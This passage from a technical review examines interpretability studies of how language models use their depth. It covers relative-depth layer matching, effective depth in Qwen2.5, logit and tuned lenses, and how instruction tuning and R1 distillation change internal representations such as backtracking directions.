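Matching by relative depth assumes that a deeper model does the same work as a shallower one in smaller steps. If Llama instead did all of GPT-2's work in its first 12 layers and something new in the other 68, layer 8 of GPT-2 would correspond to layer 8 of Llama.

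### Linear maps between a shallow and a deep model

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this assumption on Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pairing of a small-model layer with a large-model layer, about 1,300 in all, they fitted a linear map that predicts the large model's states from the small model's states for the same tokens. The error of a map is the length of the difference between the predicted and the actual state, divided by the length of the actual state.

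The lowest errors lay along the diagonal of the grid, meaning that each layer of the small model best predicted the large model's layers at about the same relative depth. Layer 14 of 28, for example, would pair with about layer 24 of 48. This suggests that the deeper model doesn't do something new with its extra layers, because then about 28 of its layers should be easy to predict from the small model and the rest should be hard.

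This is direct evidence for matching by relative depth, but it comes from one pair of models in one family. Csordás and colleagues say they tested only one pair because the maps took 80 GPU-days. The test also needs two models with the same tokenizer. GPT-2 and Llama 3 split text differently, so their states don't line up token by token, and the match between layer 8 and layer 53 remains an extrapolation. A good linear map also shows only that one state contains the information in another. Two models could hold the same information at the same relative depth after computing it differently.

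### What later layers contribute in Llama and Qwen

Most of the paper's other experiments use Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Csordás and colleagues first divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the state it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline would happen even if the updates stayed the same size, because the residual stream gets longer with depth.

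They also measured the cosine similarity between each update and the state. If the state is (3, 0), an update of (0, 1) has similarity 0 and adds something new, (−1, 0) has similarity −1 and erases part of the state, and (1, 0) has similarity 1 and strengthens it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity started near zero, became mostly positive, then turned negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it switched abruptly to positive, after which the layers mainly strengthened what was already in the state. The measure is hard to interpret for mixed updates. An update of (1, 1) has similarity 0.71 and would count as strengthening, although half of it is new.

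The strongest evidence comes from removing layers. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the updates of all later layers changed. They kept the largest change over all positions and prompts, in case a late layer mattered only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's output, so they contribute to the prediction mostly independently of each other.

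A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The first half of the network gathers information that later positions use, and the second half mostly adjusts the prediction of the next token at its own position.

The logit lens gives the same turning point. Around the middle of the network, its KL divergence from the output begins to fall and its top five tokens begin to overlap with the model's. This alone would be weak evidence, because the logit lens also fails when a state holds the right information in a form the output stage can't decode. The skipping experiments don't depend on a lens, so they make the result much more credible.

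The drop in update size also appeared near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126. Within this family, the drop therefore comes at a later layer in the model with more layers, as expected if its position depends on relative depth.

Qwen 3 fits this pattern less well. In the 8B and 14B models, skipping later layers had the same small effect on later tokens, but those layers' updates didn't shrink as much as Llama's. In Qwen 3 32B, early layers hardly build on one another's results from earlier positions. The model starts to combine information across positions at around layer 40, and a single layer moves most of it. Layer 40 of 64 is at a relative depth of 0.63, which corresponds to layer 50 of Llama 3.1 70B, where that work is largely finished. Matching the two models by relative depth would pair a layer that is still gathering context with one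 that is adjusting the next-token prediction.

The extra layers may still be useful. Csordás and colleagues also looked at 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that depth predicted a model's score even after controlling for width and feed-forward size. Their regression did not include the amount or quality of training data, so it can't show that the extra layers caused the higher scores.

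### Effective depth in Qwen2.5, from 1.5B to 32B

Effective depth is the part of a network that builds new features, as opposed to the later layers that make small refinements. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned the idea into numbers so that they could compare models of different sizes. They used three definitions of the layer where the building phase ends:

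- the layer where the average cosine similarity between updates and state turns from negative to positive
- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the output falls below half of its maximum
- the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the model's by more than 0.3

Hu and colleagues applied these to Qwen2.5 models with 28, 28, 48 and 64 layers. The instruct models, which Alibaba trained to follow instructions, give the clearest comparison across sizes, because the two smallest base models in the study are maths versions and the two largest are not. The table gives the instruct models' results on GSM8K, with relative depth in brackets. To calculate relative depth, Hu and colleagues number the layers from 0, add one to the layer number and divide by the total number of layers.

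| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | Lens KL divergence | Lens top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

By cosine similarity, the effective depth more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while the ratio stays between 0.69 and 0.75. Hu and colleagues conclude that a larger model repeats the same pattern over more layers, though they acknowledge that the two lens measures rise slightly with size. Layer count can't fully explain the differences, because the 1.5B and 7B models (the first two rows) both have 28 layers, yet the lens measures come three layers later in the 7B model.

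The measures also disagree about where the boundary is. In the 32B model it is at layer 46 or layer 60, depending on the definition, so "effective depth" has no single value for a model. Hu and colleagues describe the lens measures as somewhat unstable. In their most extreme case, the KL measure for the smallest R1-distilled model gives layer 20 on one task, layer 24 on another and layer 1 on GSM8K. A threshold at half the maximum is sensitive to a single extreme value. If the divergence were 20 at the first layer and 9 at the second, the measure would stop at the second layer even if the divergence then stayed at 9 for most of the network. The logit lens produces such extreme values on some models, such as its 29-nat average on SmolLM3.

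Distilling R1's answers into these models did not increase their effective depth.

### Whether harder questions take more layers

A model might still use its later layers only for difficult questions. If so, a researcher who used a lens to compare an easy question in one model with a hard one in another could mistake an effect of difficulty for an effect of layer count.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether models rely more on later layers for harder problems. They used a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. Stronger effects in later layers raise the score. For example, if layers 1, 2 and 3 had effects of 2, 1 and 1, it would be (2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75. They used 20 examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions. The score did not rise with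 difficulty or with the number of steps. They also replaced the state at one position with an average state in individual arithmetic prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and checked whether the answer changed. All the input tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, including those that belonged to later steps of the calculation. If the model were working through the steps in order, the tokens for later steps should have mattered into later layers than those for earlier steps.

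Hu and colleagues instead compared three tasks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K and the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. This table gives the effective depth of the same four models, measured by cosine similarity.

| Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 27 | 32 | 30 |
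| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 43 | 46 | 43 |

The value varies by a few layers between tasks, but it is never highest for the contest problems, which are by far the hardest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models do not adapt their use of depth to difficulty.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. They object that earlier work defined difficulty loosely and averaged its measurements over many tokens. They use short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", followed by "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model must complete with one word from a list of 14 relations. Difficulty is the number of relationships the model must combine, from 2 to 10, and the whole computation takes place at a single token. They ran 100 stories of each length on models with up to 14 billion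 parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi (Microsoft), Qwen and Llama families.

When the logit lens was applied at the last token of each story, the probability of family words became very high around two-thirds of the way through the layers in every model. The exact point was consistent within a model family but differed between families, with Phi-4 reaching it earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest. Relative depth is therefore a safer guide for comparing two sizes of one model family than for comparing two families.

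In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories and stayed low for both. In Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that larger models use their depth adaptively.

They also ran an experiment without a lens. They changed one relationship in a story so that the model's answer changed, then copied single states from the original run into the changed run to see which ones restored the original answer. In longer stories, copying the state at the changed word stopped restoring the answer at an earlier layer, so the information had already moved to other positions. On average, the last token also received it earlier, but this effect disappeared when the stories contained a wider mix of relationships.

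The results on pretrained models conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An effect of several layers in a 28- or 32-layer model, visible only at one token and mainly in larger models, could easily disappear when averaged over whole answers. Adaptive depth use was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories. When they updated every parameter, the models reached the answers to longer stories in later layers, but they lost their general language ability and did badly on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers changed only the attention parameters with a small low-rank update, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but their predictions settled at similar depths for all story lengths. A model that must still predict ordinary text may have few extra layers to use on harder questions.

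### Which tokens settle early

The studies above treat the network as having one boundary, while *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* follows different kinds of token separately, using tuned lenses on GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers cut English Wikipedia text at random points, had the models predict the next token, and grouped the top predicted token at each layer by how common it is in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up 23% to 25% of that text, and the tokens outside the top 1,000 make up 35% to 40%.

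The top tokens in the first layers are mostly very common ones. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common make up only about 10% of top tokens in early layers, but roughly 40% at the last layer. In Pythia 6.9B, nearly all of the first layer's top tokens from outside the 100 most common had changed by the last layer, compared with about 80% of those among the ten most common. Top tokens from later layers change less often.

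The 20% that survive show that the first layer already holds some information about the text. About a third of Pythia's final predictions are among the ten most common tokens, so a lens that picked one of those ten at random would match the final prediction only about 3% of the time.

The paper then records the layer at which the model's final token first ranks highest in the readout. For determiners such as "the", this happened at around layer 5 on average in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. For adjectives, verbs and nouns, it happened closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the readout was about twice as likely to match the final token when that token was a function word or punctuation mark.

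Part of this gap may come from the lens's default answer. Suppose a lens returned "the" at every position up to layer 19 and the model's own output from layer 20 onwards. Every position where the right token was "the" would seem to settle at layer 1, and every noun at layer 20, even though the lens's output before layer 20 didn't depend on the text. The paper also measured the last layer at which a token enters the top ranks and found the same pattern, but a constant default would produce that pattern too.

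Its results on facts are less exposed to this problem, because names are rarely the default. The researchers used MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly and grouped them by the number of tokens in the answer. One-token answers first reached the top at about layer 15 in Pythia 6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. When the answer had several tokens, the first one reached the top at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens appeared at around layers 27, 20 and 12. Once "New" is in the text, "York" is much easier to predict, and "City" is easier still. When the models answered incorrectly, later tokens still tended to appear at earlier layers than the first token, but several-token answers no longer took more layers than one-token answers.

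Models answer multiple-choice questions in the two phases mentioned earlier, first collecting the possible answers and then choosing among them. The researchers gave four worked examples before each question. In the first half of the network, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) moved into the top ranks. In the second half, their order kept changing, with some bias towards A in Pythia's middle layers. To confirm this without a lens, the researchers copied the state at the answer position of a sentiment question into a four-option knowledge question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later layer. The tuned lens predicted the switch well for GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B.

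The lens placed the switch too late in Llama 3 8B because it counted the first phase as finished only when the top tokens were exactly the listed options. In this model, "neutral" often ranked among the top tokens for a question that offered only "positive" and "negative", and a lowercase letter sometimes took the place of an option. The model had narrowed down its answer much earlier than this rule indicated.

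Most of these layer numbers come from Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether determiners settle at layer 5 in any model or at a relative depth of about 0.16. In an 80-layer model, that relative depth would be about layer 13.

### Prediction depth and the order of learning

Prediction depth requires a token to stay at the top rank, not just reach it once. Suppose the top token in a 36-layer model is "Paris" at layers 9 to 34, "the" at layer 35 and "Paris" again at layer 36. "Paris" first reaches the top rank at layer 9, but the prediction depth is 36. A change at a single late layer can therefore shift the prediction depth by most of the model's layers.

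Curth and colleagues found that the probability of family words dipped in the last layers of almost every model. On the longest family stories, Phi-4-Reasoning had up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a run of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was wrong for this model. Measured by prediction depth, its predictions for these stories would settle only at the end of the network.

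Prediction depth is a useful measure of how difficult an item is for a model. Belrose and colleagues borrowed it from research on image classifiers, which found that images the network learned late in training also needed more layers. Their comparison on Pythia 12B, described earlier, used 143 evenly spaced checkpoints released by EleutherAI. If the model's answer to a question changed to C at checkpoint 61 and stayed C, the question counted as learned at checkpoint 61.

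With the tuned lens, the correlation between learning order and prediction depth was highest for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge (0.66), and lowest for RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another (0.16). The logit lens gave a higher correlation on RTE, 0.35. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the tuned lens gave 0.41 and the logit lens −0.10.

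"Learned" here means that the answer stopped changing, whether or not it was right. On LogiQA, a four-option multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, Pythia 12B was right 21% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the correlation was still 0.50. The correlation links when an answer becomes fixed in training to where it becomes fixed in the network, and it is weak evidence of whether the model has mastered the task.

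The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show how prediction depth changes with layer count. The Pythia models would be suitable for testing this because they share their training data. If predictions for the same questions settled at layer 12 of 24 in Pythia 1.4B and at layer 18 of 36 in Pythia 12B, relative depth would be the right way to compare the models.

### Middle layers as text embeddings

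All these measures score a layer by how close it is to the next token, but a layer can also hold useful information that has little to do with the next token. Suppose a model has a width of three, every row of its unembedding matrix ends in zero, and the last entry of the state is positive for favourable reviews and negative for critical ones. The states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) then give the same logit lens readout, although a simple classifier could tell the two reviews apart.

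In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested how well the states of each layer work as text embeddings, vectors that represent whole passages. They used 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), including sorting texts into classes, grouping similar texts and ranking search results. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT (which reads text in both directions) and Mamba (which does not use attention). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had found a gain of at least 2% for Pythia 410M and two other models.

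A 24-layer model has 23 earlier layers that could outscore its last, so the best of them will usually do so by some margin through luck alone. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores therefore overstates the gain from choosing a layer in advance. Even so, an average gain as high as 16% over 32 tasks is hard to attribute to luck.

Skean and colleagues explain the result with an entropy measure of how widely the states in a prompt spread over different directions. The entropy is zero for two tokens with identical states and one bit for two tokens with perpendicular states of equal length. In Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, it drops in the middle layers, and the drop is deeper in larger models. They interpret the drop as the model discarding detail and keeping what matters, while the last layer specialises in predicting the next token. The drop is much smaller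 in BERT, which does not predict text from left to right.

Later studies agree that the last layer is often not the best but disagree about which one is. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on most kinds of MTEB task rise from the early to the middle layers, fall, and recover near the top, with the best layer usually among the last few. For lens work, this differs from a peak at mid-depth because the tokens in a readout usually make sense by the last few layers.

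The best layer also depends on how a researcher turns many token states into one vector. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models on 13 datasets. An early layer was best in 61% of runs that averaged the states of all tokens, while a late layer was best in 67% of runs that used the state of one special summary token. These percentages come mostly from models of other designs than GPT-2 and Pythia 70M, because the study tested models that read only from left to right just on multiple-choice questions. Across 383 comparisons on models that read in both directions, the best layer beat the last by an average of 3 percentage points. A rule for choosing the layer without labelled data gained 1.2 points.

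## What the training recipe changes

Two models with the same number of layers can differ internally because their developers trained them differently. Three training recipes are easy to confuse, partly because two of them are called distillation.

| Recipe | Example | Starting weights | What the model learns from | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning | Vicuna 13B | LLaMA 13B | conversations between users and a chatbot | 40, unchanged |
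| Reasoning distillation | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | solutions written by R1 | 32, unchanged |
| Distillation into fewer layers | DistilGPT-2 | every other layer of GPT-2 small | ordinary text and GPT-2's probabilities | cut from 12 to 6 |

DeepSeek trained R1 with a mixture of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). The smaller distilled models learned by imitating R1's text. These models and Vicuna have the same layers and width as the models they started from, so a researcher can copy a lens layer by layer between each model and its starting model. This isn't possible with DistilGPT-2, which has only half as many layers as GPT-2.

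### Copying a lens from LLaMA to Vicuna

Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens for LLaMA 13B to Vicuna, copying only the translators (the learned matrix and offset for each layer) and using Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. For comparison, they trained another lens directly on Vicuna. They trained both lenses on RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, and tested them on RedPajama text and a set of dialogues from Anthropic.

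On RedPajama, the copied lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the lens trained on Vicuna. At about four bytes per English token, that is about 1.2 bits per token, so the worst case is not negligible. On the dialogues, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The copied lens did much better than the logit lens.

The dialogue result is weaker evidence than it seems because neither lens was trained on dialogues. Training on Vicuna's states gave no advantage on dialogues, but a lens trained on dialogues might have outperformed both.

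Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning barely changes the representations that the tuned lens relies on, and they suggest using lenses to monitor fine-tuning. For example, if a copied lens got worse at layer 20 but not at layer 10, that would suggest the representations at layer 20 had changed more. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and Vicuna's training changed how the model converses more than what it can do.

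Instruction fine-tuning also has little effect on effective depth, the part of the network that builds new features. In the measurements by Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B and its instruct version differ by at most two layers out of 48 on any measure or task, and the two 32B versions differ by at most three out of 64. The smaller sizes don't allow a clean comparison because their base models are the maths versions.

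### Effective depth after distilling R1

A distilled model writes long solutions before it answers, so it might also have learned to do more computation in its later layers at each token. Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing four R1-distilled Qwen models with the base models DeepSeek started from. The table gives the distilled model's effective depth minus the base model's, in layers. Each cell lists the differences on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME 2024, in that order.

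| Size | Layers | Cosine similarity | Lens KL divergence | Lens top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | +1, 0, +1 | 0, −21, +1 | 0, 0, +1 |
| 7B | 28 | 0, +5, 0 | +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, 0 |
| 14B | 48 | −1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| 32B | 64 | −1, −4, 0 | −2, −2, −2 | 0, −1, −2 |

In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the effective depths of the distilled model and its base are within two layers of each other. The difference of −21 layers (distilled minus base) comes from an unstable value of layer 1 for the smallest distilled model. The difference of +5 comes from an unusual value for the 7B base model, whose effective depth is 11 on GSM8K but 16 on the other two tasks. At 14B and 32B, the distilled model never has a greater effective depth than its base.

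Hu and colleagues also ran three tests that don't use a lens. They skipped layers, replaced the state at one token with an average state, and used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each layer's states contributed to the scores of the answer tokens. The results were again similar for the distilled and base models. Hu and colleagues conclude that the distilled models reason better because they write more text, not because they do more with each token. A 28-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering runs all its layers 1,000 times, and each run can use the tokens from earlier runs.

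The paper calls the differences insignificant, but its table has single values without error bars. It also covers only Qwen models, so the result may not hold for the Llama-based models. And a model could keep the same effective depth while the information in each layer changes.

### A backtracking direction in the base model

Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning one line of thought and trying another, frequently after the word "Wait". R1-Distill-Llama-8B does this, but Llama 3.1 8B does not. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the source of the behaviour in the residual stream.

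GPT-4o marked where the distilled model backtracked in 300 of its own solutions. Both models were then run on these solutions, and each model's direction is its average state shortly before the marked points minus its average state over the solutions as a whole.

The most effective directions came from around layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which is usually the start of the preceding sentence. The base model's direction and the distilled model's had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

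Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model's states made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as reliably as its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that fine-tuning later connected to backtracking. Control directions, such as one taken from passages of ordinary deduction, had a much smaller effect. Random noise had some effect too, which suggests that small disturbances can make the distilled model backtrack.

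Ward and colleagues multiplied the base model's layer 10 direction by the unembedding matrix and found that it did not raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did raise them, but were less effective at causing backtracking. So someone reading layer 10 with the logit lens would see no sign of the "Wait" that comes about ten tokens later.

A Jacobian lens fitted to the distilled model might detect the direction that the model's later layers turn into backtracking. A lens copied from the base model would probably miss it, because the base model's later layers don't turn this direction into backtracking.

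The direction doesn't explain backtracking on its own, since it is present at many positions where the model doesn't backtrack and sometimes absent where it does. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals the model uses. They tested only one distilled model.

### Features found only in distilled models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They used a crosscoder, a small network that rewrites the states of two models at the same token as a sum of a few shared building blocks called features. Each feature has a direction in each model, and the lengths of the two directions show which model uses it. If a feature's direction has length 3 in the distilled model and 1 in the base model, the distilled model's share is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature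 equally, and a share near 1 means that only the distilled model uses it.

One study trained crosscoders with 32,768 features to compare the R1-distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to their base models, using states from halfway through each network. Half of the text was R1's reasoning and half was general text. For most features, the distilled model's share of the decoder norm was near 0.5, meaning that both models represented the feature about equally strongly. The few features found only in the distilled models included some for self-correction and for checking an answer. The average share was highest for the 14B model, so larger distilled models may develop more features of their own.

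Baek and Tegmark then removed features that were more specific to the distilled model and active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". The scores of these words dropped sharply in the distilled model but hardly changed in the base model. Strengthening a single feature could make the distilled model check its answer repeatedly, even for "What is 5-1?".

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained crosscoders on the same pair of Llama models that Ward and colleagues studied, and again found that the models shared most features at layer 15. They ranked all the features by their effect on the probability of "wait". None of the 50 that raised it most were unique to the base model, while a noticeable number of the 50 that lowered it most were unique to the distilled model. Steering with one feature that promotes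 "wait" reduced accuracy on 100 maths problems from 81% to 61%, while steering with three features that suppress it left accuracy between 79% and 84%.

Both conclusions can be true, because a model can reuse old representations and add new ones. A cosine similarity of 0.74 means that about 55% of the squared length of the distilled model's backtracking direction lies along the base model's, and the other 45% could be new. The studies also looked at different positions. Ward and colleagues took states from several tokens before the backtracking, while Baek and Tegmark chose features active on "Wait" and similar words. A signal that the base model already had could activate a new feature a few tokens later, but no one has traced such a path through a model.

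The crosscoder labels of base, shared and fine-tuned are also imperfect, as Troitskii and colleagues warn. Some reasoning features may only detect or produce particular words. When Troitskii and colleagues strengthened the features that most promote "wait", the model often produced strings such as "WaitWait", and they suspect that these features only contribute to the word itself. Removing such a feature would lower the score of "Wait" in the distilled model, as Baek and Tegmark observed, even if the feature played no other part in the reasoning.

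Kim, Jung and colleagues (*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, 2026) looked for the change in a model's weights instead of its hidden states. They trained three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on solutions from several teachers, including R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They limited each student's update to 16 directions in each weight matrix. Students whose teachers wrote out long reasoning shared five to eight of those directions. Removing the shared directions cut words such as "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of their earlier frequency in all nine combinations of teacher and student.

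The students probably don't store this behaviour only in the shared directions. In most combinations, removing random directions of the same total size often worked almost as well as removing the shared ones. Adding the shared part at double strength to a student trained on short answers made it write "wait" early on, but it rarely finished a solution.

### Reading a model while it reasons

R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes its reasoning between two markers and then gives its answer. From about layer 5, subtracting the average residual stream state of reasoning tokens from that of answer tokens gives a direction that separates the two groups, and the gap widens with depth. Along this direction, the average state moves abruptly from the reasoning group to the answer group at the marker that closes the reasoning. A comparison restricted to words that occur in both parts gives nearly the same direction,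 so word choice doesn't explain the separation. However, the direction for maths questions differs from the one for subjects such as philosophy and history.

A lens trained on ordinary text might misread the reasoning part because the later layers may add something different there. In the two-token model without normalisation, suppose the later layers add an average of (3, 0) on ordinary text, so the tuned lens learns an offset of (3, 0). If they add (0, 3) on reasoning text, the lens still adds (3, 0).

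| Text | Middle state | Final state | Model: P(A) | Lens trained on ordinary text: P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| reasoning | (1, 2) | (1, 5) | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The lens decodes the reasoning state as a confident prediction of A when the model is about to choose B. A real translator could avoid this error if the state encoded which kind of text the model was writing, because the matrix could then correct for the difference. But it could learn that correction only from training text that contained both kinds, and web pages contain little text like R1's reasoning.

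A model's representation of a word may also change during long reasoning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models solving a block-stacking puzzle whose actions have misleading names. As the reasoning went on, a model's state at an action's name moved closer to the average representation of that action across versions of the puzzle that named it differently. The change levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. The DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B model showed the same pattern, so a fixed lens might misread a word early in a solution and read it correctly later, or the other way round.

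Researchers also train lenses on texts much shorter than the long solutions that reasoning models write. Belrose and colleagues used pieces of 2,048 tokens, and Anthropic trained its Jacobian lens on sequences of 128 tokens, so neither lens was trained on states several thousand tokens into a solution.

No one seems to have published a test of a lens trained on ordinary text and applied to a distilled model's reasoning. The Vicuna experiment comes closest, but its dialogues didn't contain long reasoning. A direct test would be to train one lens on web text and another on R1's solutions, then compare both lenses' predictions with the model's output on new solutions. The logit lens isn't trained on any text, so it avoids the mismatch between training text and reasoning text.

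The position being read may also not contain the answer yet. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied how information moves from the reasoning to the answer in three distilled models. They first measured which attention heads, the units in a layer's attention part, attend to the reasoning while the model writes its answer. The ten heads that attended to it most were mainly in the layers below.

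| Model | Layers in the network | Main layers looking back at the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 8 to 16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 14 to 22 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 12 to 20 |

One of these heads helped explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lost the constant term while simplifying an expression. When the model wrote "C is 0", the head was attending strongly to an earlier remark that a different term was zero, so the model had apparently confused the two terms.

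A head can attend to a token without using it, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the states directly. They wrote pairs of questions, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They ran the model on both questions, copied states between the two runs one layer and one token at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards the other run's answer. A score of 0 means no change, and a score near 1 means the answer switched.

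Copying the state at the one reasoning token that decides the answer gave a score of up to about 0.5 in the earlier layers. The effect faded in the middle layers, at about the same depth where copying the states of the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect. This suggests that attention moves the result from the reasoning to the answer position at that depth. So if a lens shows nothing useful at the answer position in an early layer, the model may already have stored the result at an earlier token.

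The layers involved also depend on the model family. In the Llama model, the heads are mostly in the second quarter of the network, while in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B they begin at the halfway point. Llama 3.1 70B also combined information across positions at an earlier relative depth than Qwen 3 32B. Neither is a DeepSeek distilled model, so the difference may come from the base models rather than the distillation. Zhang and colleagues used only a few dozen question pairs and adjusted the text so that both runs had the same length and layout.

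Probes can also recover information from a distilled model's middle layers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered steps in the solutions that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes after its reasoning, then trained classifiers on each layer's states. Layer 20 of 28 was best for detecting whether an error would carry through to later steps. The classifiers were about five percentage points less accurate than similar ones on a Gemma model. However, the distilled model solved only 38.5% of GSM8K problems in this set-up, compared with about 85% in DeepSeek's published results, so the classifiers may have learned from unusually poor solutions.

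### Fewer layers: GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

DistilGPT-2 has six layers of width 768, copied from every other layer of GPT-2 small and then trained on text and on GPT-2's output probabilities. It is a worse language model than its teacher, with a perplexity of 17.6 on a collection of simple stories against GPT-2's 11.5. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the two models on 1,000 of these stories and matched their layers in two ways. Same-index matching pairs layer 5 of one with layer 5 of the other. Proportional matching pairs layer 5, the student's last, with layer 11, the teacher's last. (Both models number their layers from 0.)

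Faumi and Sumanathilaka first compared the states with CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same set of texts. The average was 0.75 when layers were matched by index and 0.92 when they were matched by relative depth. The student's last layer scored only 0.31 against GPT-2's layer 5, whereas the late layers averaged 0.79 when matched by relative depth. They conclude that the student fits the teacher's whole computation into fewer steps instead of stopping halfway through it. Some of this similarity is built in, because the student started from layers spread across the teacher and learned to reproduce its output. The result still favours matching by relative depth, as did the experiments on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

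They also used what they call a tuned logit lens, but by their formula it is the plain logit lens, since it has no translator. The table shows how often its top token was the actual next token, with layers matched by relative depth.

| DistilGPT-2 layer | GPT-2 layer | Student's accuracy divided by teacher's | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.13 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.10 | +3.9 |
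| 2 | 4 | 1.32 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.28 | +3.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.35 | +6.8 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.97 | −0.6 |

The student, DistilGPT-2, has more accurate readouts than GPT-2 at every layer but the last. The largest ratio between their accuracies is 2.10, but the gap there is 3.9 points, which implies accuracies of only about 7.5% and 3.5%. Part of the student's lead may come from how the table pairs layers, because in every row but the last GPT-2 has completed a smaller share of its network. For example, the table pairs the student's layer 1 with GPT-2's layer 2. Counting from 0, the student has then finished two of its six layers, while GPT-2 has finished three of its twelve.

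Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that the student does worse at every layer when they compare layers with the same index, with a ratio of up to 3.95. But by their definition, a ratio of 3.95 means the student is almost four times as accurate. A more accurate student is expected here, because at layer 4 DistilGPT-2 has one layer left and GPT-2 has seven.

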